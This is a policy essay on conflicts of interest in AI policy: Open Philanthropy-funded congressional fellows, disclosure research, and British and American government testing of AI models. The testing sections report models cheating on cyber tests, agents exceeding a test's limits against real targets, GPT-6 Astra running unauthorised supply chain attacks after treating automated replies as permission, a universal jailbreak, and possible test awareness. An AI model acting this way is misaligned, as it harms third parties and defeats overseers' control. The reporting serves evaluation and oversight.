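Bordelon focused on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022. Through it, he reported, Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, after setting aside nearly $3 million for the first group. The three senators who led on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

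The arrangement was public, but a legislator would have had to look for it. Horizon's website carried the fellows' biographies. Open Philanthropy had advertised the programme under its own name in 2021, on a page that listed "drafting legislation" among the tasks of congressional fellows. According to a footnote, Open Philanthropy would pay some fellows directly and others through a think tank or partner, depending mainly on what the host organisation required or preferred. Senate rules require supervisors to report to the ethics committee when an outsider pays someone to work in their office for more than four weeks, but the payer named in that report may be an intermediary rather than the original donor.

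Bordelon wrote that the Personnel Act lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill as well as in agencies. But the statute's list of federal agencies does not name members' offices, and congressional fellowships rest mainly on each chamber's own rules. This matters because section 208 covers fellows in agencies but not those in senators' offices.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the Horizon programme a conflict of interest. He said that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has policy interests, or draft bills or educate lawmakers where their backers might gain. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He compared the programme to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign-policy experts in congressional offices through a foundation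 that only appeared independent.

Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. He said Horizon now operated independently, but he did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even at the start, when Horizon's founders worked for Open Philanthropy as consultants. Both men pointed out that other groups also pay for congressional technology fellows.

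The denial about screening is the weakest part of the reply. An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, and some fellows have since published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. Still, there is fair evidence that the funder hoped to attract people who already shared its concerns. Bordelon did not report that Horizon or Open Philanthropy told any fellow what to write.

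It is also hard to see how Anthropic gained from the policies that Open Philanthropy's grantees proposed. Alstott and Matheny wanted licensing, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". OpenAI's chief executive did favour licensing, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, but as a grant, not in exchange for shares.

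Moskovitz's funding continued. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, from late 2025, reported that Good Ventures, another foundation he runs with his wife, Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. By then Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican congressional offices and six with Democratic ones. Horizon told the paper that its donors and fellows spanned the ideological spectrum and that host offices decided what fellows worked on.

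Banks, now a senator, had hosted one of the nine. While the fellow was there, his office wrote letters with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for top chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. Banks, a leading advocate of disclosing foreign money, had accepted a free staff member whose pay came largely from a domestic funder with views on the subject.

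Offices accept these fellows because they need them. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, the charity evaluator Founders Pledge's case for donating to Horizon, says that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. Stretton's rule would end the conflict, but it would also leave members more dependent on company lobbyists unless Congress paid for its own experts. Skaggs's demand is much easier to meet, because an office could state on a fellow's page which organization pays her and who funds that organization.

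### Matheny, Buchanan and the Cruz letters

In July 2024 Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, announced an inquiry into whether companies were using the Personnel Act to shape AI policy (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin. Officials*). His letters of 1 July, which cite Bordelon's article, went to the heads of the National Science Foundation, the Commerce and Transportation departments and the Federal Trade Commission, among others (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Technology executives had earlier helped to fund dozens of science jobs in the administration through the Act, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

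He also claimed that large AI companies were influencing the administration "from the inside" to advance an anti-competitive agenda, and he named Moskovitz. A separate letter later that year asked the attorney general to examine whether foreign groups, including Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI, should have registered as foreign agents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) says that the centre had co-hosted a conference in San Francisco and lobbied federal lawmakers. Cruz could cite a registration law against a British nonprofit, but no comparable law covers an American foundation that pays for policy staff.

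The best evidence on one of these loans appeared only in April 2026, in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Before running RAND, Matheny was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and he held senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. Records the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that he used the Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan, who directed a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, to help shape AI policy.

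CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown went on paying Buchanan's salary and benefits while he worked at the White House, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. The records therefore show that taxpayers bore the cost, which refutes any charge that a funder paid his salary while he made policy.

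Disclosing funding and giving up interests don't remove the apparent conflict. Matheny hired from the centre he had founded, and one donor had supported nearly all of its work. Buchanan then helped design the limits on exporting advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. An outsider could reasonably ask whether the donor's interests had anything to do with the controls.

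The dates make direct influence by Anthropic less likely. Open Philanthropy made its first CSET grant, $55 million, before the centre opened in 2019, and Anthropic did not exist until 2021. The first big chip controls came in October 2022, more than two years before Anthropic's 2025 letter. The remaining $42 million arrived in 2021, the year Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, so its timing doesn't rule out such influence. The Examiner conceded that ties to CSET don't prove that the centre or its donors dictated anyone's opinions.

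Buchanan told the paper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" while on leave from his professorship and had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Congress passed the Act to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts. This is a good answer about legality and salary, but it doesn't address the suspicion that officials from one donor's network will tend to hire one another, which reimbursement records couldn't settle.

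The Trump administration also borrows people from companies with a stake in AI policy. Its Tech Force recruits technologists for two-year stints in federal agencies, and FedScoop's *OSTP's Kratsios touts 'incredible' interest in Tech Force* lists OpenAI, xAI, Google and Meta among the partner firms. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, praised the companies for letting employees "go do a tour in the government". An engineer who expects to return to OpenAI afterwards has a more direct interest in AI policy than a Georgetown professor whose centre had a rich donor.

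### Moskovitz's shares and Sacks's waivers

Moskovitz has tried to remove the cause of the suspicion. He invested early in Anthropic, in a $124 million funding round in 2021. When Bordelon asked about the investment in 2023, Moskovitz pledged to put any returns back into philanthropy. According to the Examiner, he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

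Since the transfer, he can no longer personally profit if a grantee's warning helps Anthropic. But the divestment is incomplete because the charity now has the shares. If Anthropic prospers, the charity has more to give away, and the nonprofits that depend on it may benefit. Selling the shares to outside buyers and spending the proceeds on other causes would have removed that link too. The transfer also came too late for the officials whom critics associate with him, since Buchanan and Matheny had already left the White House.

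Sacks had the kind of financial interests that section 208 was written to address. He stayed a partner in his venture firm, Craft Ventures, while he advised the president. According to a White House waiver in March 2025, he and the firm had sold more than $200 million of crypto-related holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. The waiver let him work on crypto policy despite the holdings he kept. Another waiver later that year covered AI. In November the New York Times (2025), in *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends*, counted 708 technology investments that he still held, at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules and that the job had cost him money.

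Sacks had given up a great deal, and the waivers made much of his financial position public. They also let him keep making AI policy while he held AI investments. Buchanan needed no waiver for Moskovitz's Anthropic shares because he didn't own them. The law therefore treats Sacks as more conflicted, which seems right, even though Sacks played down the danger of AGI and Buchanan worked for an administration that took it seriously.

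### What disclosure does to speakers and listeners

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Their 147 participants acted as estimators or advisers. An estimator briefly saw a jar of coins from a distance, received written advice and guessed what the coins were worth. The adviser could study the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed high, and in half of those cases the estimator knew this.

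Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden reason to push the guess up suggested about $20, and those whose reason was disclosed suggested about $24. The estimators they advised guessed about $14, $17 and $18 on average, respectively. Disclosure raised the advice by about $4, but estimators discounted it by less than $3 more. Estimators earned less when they knew about the conflict than when they didn't.

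Cain and his co-authors offered two explanations. An adviser who expects listeners to discount her advice may exaggerate to compensate, as the lab does in Sobel and Crawford's model. She may also feel free to mislead people once she has disclosed her interests. Psychologists call this moral licensing, and attempts to reproduce it in other settings have had mixed results. Even without moral licensing, an adviser may exaggerate to offset the discounting, which would worry a legislator just as much.

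In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found another problem with disclosure across six experiments. People who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the adviser less, but they could feel more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing looked like refusing to help the adviser. The pressure fell when the disclosure came from someone else, when people chose in private, or when they could change their minds later. A senator usually has all three protections, since reporters and staff can tell her who funds a witness and she votes weeks afterwards. A junior staffer in a one-to-one briefing has fewer of these protections.

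Disclosure can also make listeners discount good evidence. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, gave 269 doctors summaries of trials of invented drugs and varied each trial's quality and stated funder. The odds that doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when the stated funder was a company as when it was the National Institutes of Health. The drop was about the same for rigorous trials as for poor ones. An official's colleagues may likewise dismiss a sound test along with a weak forecast if they hear that Open Philanthropy funded them.

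Disclosure worked better when advisers could refuse the conflict of interest. In three experiments with real money, Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that the prospect of disclosure led advisers to turn down conflicts so that they would have none to report. Sah (2019) later found that disclosure reduced bias where a norm of putting the client first was strong, as in medicine, but didn't help where the norm was commercial. These findings favour permanent disclosure rules for officials over disclosure on the day of the hearing, since a rule known in advance gives a think tank or an official time to avoid a grant that would create a conflict.

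Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with AI experts or think-tank witnesses. Experiments with coins and invented drugs are poor substitutes for a hearing, where speakers have reputations and opponents check what they say. Still, the evidence is fairly clear that disclosure tends to lower trust, though not reliably by the right amount. Disclosure can make a biased speaker's advice worse, but it can also persuade people to avoid interests that would bias them.

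Recusal and divestment don't depend on listeners correctly judging how much to discount a warning. Recusal works when the interest is narrow, for example when an official's husband works for one lab that is bidding for one contract. It works badly for AGI because an official who stayed out of everything that might help or harm Anthropic would have to leave AI policy, taking her expertise with her.

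Divestment suits AGI better, and former lab employees who gave up equity to speak freely have gone further than most officials. But shares in private companies can be hard to sell, and officials can only disclose a former employer, a friendship or a worldview they formed at a centre with one donor.

### The three tests

The charge of capture against the Horizon fellows and Buchanan spread beyond any one camp. A watchdog group and a former Democratic congressman made it in 2023, Cruz made it in 2024, and the Examiner was still pursuing it in 2026. The damage was modest. Republican offices went on hosting fellows, and the Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its own Horizon fellow full-time before Cruz, its senior Republican, opened his inquiry. Sacks faced the charge too, although he had sold more assets than most officials will ever own.

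On the second test, checking confirmed that Open Philanthropy had paid for the fellows, which the organisation never denied, but did not support the suggestion that private money paid Buchanan's White House salary. Disclosure helped to establish who paid whom, but it did not help anyone check what these people said about AI. Knowing every grant to RAND, for example, would not help a reader judge whether Alstott was right about existential risk.

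Some people outside the warners' camp did respond. Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", and Banks and Warren worked together on chips. Disclosure can't explain these responses, because the Senate required none from Alstott and Banks's office would not discuss its fellow. These senators might have reacted the same way if the grants had been disclosed to them, but nobody has tested this.

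The most avoidable failure was disclosing too late. Studies of mock trials have found that damaging facts usually do less harm when a party reveals them first, an effect that lawyers call stealing thunder. The monthly reimbursement was Buchanan's best defense, but the record of it stayed in government files for years while Cruz and others criticized officials like him over who paid them. The White House could have published the loan agreement in 2021 and named CSET's main donor, which would have left critics able to complain about the donor but not the salary.

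## Relying on government-run testing

Government-run testing directly addresses whether an official's views are right, which disclosure leaves open. Public employees test AI models, usually with access the lab grants, and the official cites their results instead of relying on the lab's word or her own judgement.

American and British officials mostly rely on two bodies for testing, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026. AISI publishes much of what it finds, while the American government has moved most of its testing out of public view.

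### From a lab's permission to a minister's speech

Government testing begins with a lab's agreement. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". Both companies signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. The companies agreed to supply models with few or no guardrails, but *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* notes that the administration did not disclose the details. Any of the five could refuse the next request. Chinese labs that publish their models' weights (the numbers that make a model work) cannot refuse, because anyone can download and test the models.

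The lab also controls which version the testers see, and when. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and then received a later version that did markedly better. An official quoting the April figures in May would have understated the model's abilities. Test results can also come out too late to be used in any public argument about a release. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* shows that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release but published the result about two weeks afterwards.

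Labs have the least say over the tasks. AISI's staff design those with help from security firms and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. American testers rely more on a private company for at least one of their tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI says it developed with the centre to measure how much models help with work that could be harmless or dangerous. Scale kept the questions from the models beforehand so that none could have learned the answers. But Meta, which also builds models, has owned about half of Scale since 2025, so a critic could object to the test because of Scale's ownership alone.

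Testers usually want a model's safeguards off so that they measure its ability rather than the filters that block dangerous requests. Only the lab can supply a model in that state. Results from a model without safeguards overstate what an ordinary user could get from the public product, as OpenAI pointed out when AISI published its December findings. They may also understate the model's full ability, because AISI limits the computing power used in each attempt and expects that models would do better with more.

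Models can also spoil a test. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber tests, which it defined as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) put the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. In a later incident, AISI found that agents had gone beyond the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. Some of the actions targeted real people and organisations. AISI had left internet access on, and OpenAI wrote that the agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use it. AISI shut the runs down within an hour of the alert and disclosed the failure itself.

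Outsiders know least about the review before publication. The terms of the American agreements are secret, so they can't tell whether a lab may ask for cuts. AISI has at least published findings that a lab would have preferred to leave out. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its researchers took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that got past the model's safeguards on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

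Labs also publicise the testers' findings, and choose which to feature. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two vulnerabilities in the company's ChatGPT Agent and combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. It presents this as a success for collaboration, which is fair, since the testing improved the product. But a year later, OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra omitted unfavourable independent findings that appeared in the longer technical document released with it, as the security company Socket points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

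Finally, an official cites the result. When AISI published a survey of two years of testing in December 2025, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the survey put "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of the subject. He used it mainly to reassure people. In Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, he praised AISI for working directly with developers to find and fix weaknesses. A critic of the labs might object to such close cooperation, but without it AISI would have had no unreleased models to test.

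### What Britain published in 2026

AISI uses two main kinds of cyber test. In a capture-the-flag task, the testers hide a piece of text in a computer system and the model has to break in and find it. A cyber range is a harder test, a simulated network in which the model must carry out many steps in sequence, as a real intruder would.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. It failed at Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

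| AISI published | Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| About 1 May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| Later in May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Later in May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Later in May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| 1 December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
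| 1 December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| 1 December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The early ranges were easy targets, with no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks when given access and told to attack.

Zero Energy was meant to be much harder than the earlier ranges, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according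 to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

AISI disclosed that the safeguards were off, that no human or AI team was responding to the attack, and that one set of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's admission that they had started "from a position of assumed compromise". These are serious limits, but they applied equally to GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time. The improvement between models is therefore better supported than any claim about what Astra would do to a real company.

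In September AISI had tested whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within its instructions. The testers gave it a simulated security exercise and watched for supply chain attacks, in which an intruder corrupts software that other people will install. The model completed one, outside the scope of the exercise, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that the model often asked for permission and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes took that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. AISI's main reservation was that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed it was in a simulation.

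British officials made the most use of the December result. Peter Haigh, a senior technologist at the NCSC, called it a significant step up and urged organisations to take old systems offline and fix vulnerabilities within hours. He also warned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. His advice, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, is a good model for citing a test because he gave the test's limits along with his warning.

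The prime minister went further, saying on 30 November, a day before AISI published, that it was time to draw a clear line to ensure that people keep control of AI. AISI had already shared the Zero Energy findings with Downing Street, according to TRT Haber. Those findings show that a model can break into a simulated network when told to. The September test bears more directly on control, because the model attacked things it had no permission to attack. The timing suggests the testing influenced the speech, but an AI-enabled cyberattack had also crippled Britain's benefits system the week before, and King Charles had called an AI safety summit for that Friday.

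### How the American results went out of view

CAISI's predecessor began much as AISI did. In late 2024 the two bodies jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and AISI published the findings on its website. Under Trump, CAISI's most prominent public evaluations were of Chinese models. It published one of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, which found security weaknesses, and another of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. The second combined nine widely used public benchmarks, in subjects from cybersecurity to mathematics, with one private programming test, so outsiders could rerun most of it and check the results fairly easily. It also suited American labs, since it compared their products with a competitor's. That doesn't make the comparison wrong, but a body that published evaluations only of foreign companies would invite the charge that it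 was promoting domestic ones.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Labs may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create mandatory licensing. It does not name CAISI, but the agencies must consult the head of CAISI's parent institute.

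A lab keeps considerable influence under this design because it can decline to take part, and if it does take part, the access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves gaps if major developers decline to join, and that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency either.

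There are sensible reasons to classify some of this work. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same, and labs can't train a model to pass a test they haven't seen. But an official who cites a classified score is asking listeners to trust her, and testing was supposed to make that unnecessary. A policy memo in Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the NSA helps to set the standard and then judges which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres do the assessments, at an estimated cost of $30–75 million in the first year, since their contracts restrict outside work and labs can't pay them. The memo also warns of capture in the choice of trusted partners, because the government has published no criteria for deciding which firms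 get the most capable models early.

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that the administration had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Budd praised the NSA and supported the order's aims. His argument was mostly about competitiveness: he wrote that open findings help American researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. His letter contains no forecast about AGI.

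Democrats objected to a different kind of secrecy. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 3 August, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly complained of standards that were "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable". On 12 June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over an undisclosed security concern. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide. The department lifted the last restrictions 18 days later, after private negotiations. The senators asked what standards the government applied, which agencies made the decisions and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*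 (2026), from Warner's office, presented the letter as a demand for predictable rules. The senators stressed that uncertainty might push customers towards Chinese models.

*Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that during the Anthropic dispute, while the company was trying to restore its models, it said that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The researchers may well have said so, but if a government testing body doesn't publish its findings, the public hears them from the company with the most to gain from a good result.

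The government still published some of its work. In July CAISI and AISI jointly published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models in cyber ability. In October CAISI, the NSA and the government's cyber defence agency issued voluntary guidance for American labs on incidents during AI training and testing, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises.

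By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. A fuller Spanish version, América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three senior officials would move there. Critics feared the White House might alter or bury findings in deference to the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Either could happen, but an official who cited the centre's work would now have to defend its independence from the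 White House as well as from the labs.

### A cyber test supports a cyber claim

Breaking into networks is only one of the abilities an AGI would need. AISI says in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that its evidence does not show "when AI will reach any particular capability threshold".

A rough calculation shows how much a forecast based on AISI's tests can shift. AISI estimates how long a cyber task would take a human expert, finds the longest tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and tracks how fast that length doubles. Suppose a model manages eight-hour tasks, and an official wants to know when it will manage a month's work, or about 167 hours. That takes log₂(167 ÷ 8), or about 4.4, doublings. AISI's November 2025 estimate of eight months per doubling gives a wait of about 35 months, while its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months gives about 21.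 The estimated wait would have fallen by more than a year in three months, and it would still cover only cyber tasks like those in AISI's set. The longest of those is 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more, so the tests provide little evidence about longer work. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction.

The results still have some bearing on AGI. AISI regards the hacking ability of Mythos and GPT-5.5 as a by-product of general gains in reasoning, coding and working without supervision, which matter for many other tasks. The failed prediction about Zero Energy also suggests that even specialists were underestimating the pace of progress. An official can fairly say that these tests make her more worried about rapid progress in general. If she says they show that AGI is three years away, she is adding her own forecast, and critics can ask what it is based on.

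Tests also support claims about a model's ability much better than claims that it is unique. In June 2026 more than 100 security experts disputed that Anthropic's Mythos was uniquely capable. This matters for the charge of capture because Anthropic gains prestige if officials treat its model as uniquely dangerous. By then AISI's own results gave the experts considerable support. On its expert capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, stressed that the OpenAI model was generally available, whereas Anthropic had restricted Mythos to a few dozen organisations. He also linked to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that did as well with more help from its user.

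The later version of Mythos completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts in May, against three of ten for GPT-5.5, and it alone had solved Cooling Tower. But ten attempts is a small sample. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance more than a third of the time if the two models were equally good. Cooling Tower is better evidence that Mythos was ahead, though by December two OpenAI models had solved a harder range. Mythos was probably the most capable model at hacking for some weeks in the spring, but officials could more easily have defended describing it as one of several fast-improving models. AISI's tests are not evidence for or against the separate claim that Mythos broke into classified systems.

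### The charge against the testers

Testers can also be accused of capture. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. The Hill reported that the White House pushed him out four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic, which was then fighting the administration over military use of its models. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which the department picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still going through the hiring process. Fall, who had not worked at an AI lab, resigned after three months. Neither report mentions anyone accusing Burns of skewing a test, and he had little or no time to run one. His past at Anthropic created an apparent conflict of interest, but the government could have kept him out of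 decisions about Anthropic and let him run the rest. Excluding everyone with such a past would rule out many qualified testers, because the labs are where many people learn to test these models. AISI reported in 2024 that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind.

### Did testing answer the charge?

The charge of capture apparently cost Burns the post. AISI's results have fared better. The main objections to the Zero Energy test were about realism, and AISI raised most of them itself. It would also be odd for a body that served OpenAI to report on GPT-5.5's jailbreak and GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks. In the United States, testing itself drew some suspicion. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* ends with an editorial comment that mandatory government tests could help "thwart open-source competitors through regulatory capture", which is close to Sacks's complaint about Anthropic.

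On the second test, AISI's claims have mostly held up when checked, though some have been revised. In April it reported a score of 73% for Mythos on expert tasks, and a few weeks later it reported 68.6%. Newer versions of the same model changed the results again. OpenAI's account of the incident in which agents exceeded their limits matches AISI's count of two unauthorised actions by GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can't rerun everything, because they lack access to unreleased models with the safeguards off. They could check much of CAISI's DeepSeek work, but none of the classified benchmarks.

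Republican support for CAISI is the strongest sign of action from outside the warners' camp. On the day Budd wrote his letter, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee had advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte to put the centre into law. Both men were defending the testing body, and Budd's reasons were research and competition with China. Trump's order came after Anthropic had announced in April what Mythos could do, so the company's claim may have influenced the White House more than any government test. In Britain the NCSC acted quickly on AISI's findings, but it had helped to review the test and works for the same government. The Hugging Face break-in, which METR investigated, also makes any later comparison harder. Haigh's advice on old systems and faster repairs is the clearest case of a test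 changing what an official asked people to do, but he was warning about hackers, not AGI.

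## Citing intelligence and classified briefings

Critics seldom accuse intelligence analysts of working for an AI company. Analysts are public employees covered by section 208, and some of their facts come from intercepted messages and foreign agents, which AI companies don't control. Analysts also follow written professional standards that don't bind a senator's adviser or a think-tank scholar.

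These advantages matter less for AGI than for most threats. American spy agencies mainly collect information abroad, so they may know things about a Chinese lab that American AI companies don't. But the best evidence that AGI is near, if there is any, is probably inside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Intelligence analysts learn about these companies' unreleased models largely from the companies themselves or from tests they agree to, so they depend on the companies for facts, as Sacks admitted he did.

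### What the professional standards require

The standards exist largely because a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most formal kind of joint judgement, wrongly concluded in October 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The United States invaded the following March. A research paper from National Intelligence University, which trains intelligence officers, explains that this estimate and the attacks of September 2001 led Congress to pass a law in 2004 that requires reviews of analysts' work. The same law, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, calls for someone to ensure that finished intelligence is "independent of political considerations".

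Intelligence Community Directive 203 turned the law into rules for analysts in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's spy agencies, has since revised the directive. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) forbids analysts to shape their work to suit a particular audience, agenda or policy, which would cover an AI lab's agenda as well as a president's.

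Analysts must also describe how good their sources are, including each source's access, motivation and possible bias. If an analyst took a claim about a model's abilities from Anthropic, she should tell her readers that Anthropic gains when people are impressed by its models. The House's Truth in Testimony rule doesn't require witnesses to describe their sources this way.

When analysts give a probability, they must use terms from a fixed scale:

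| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

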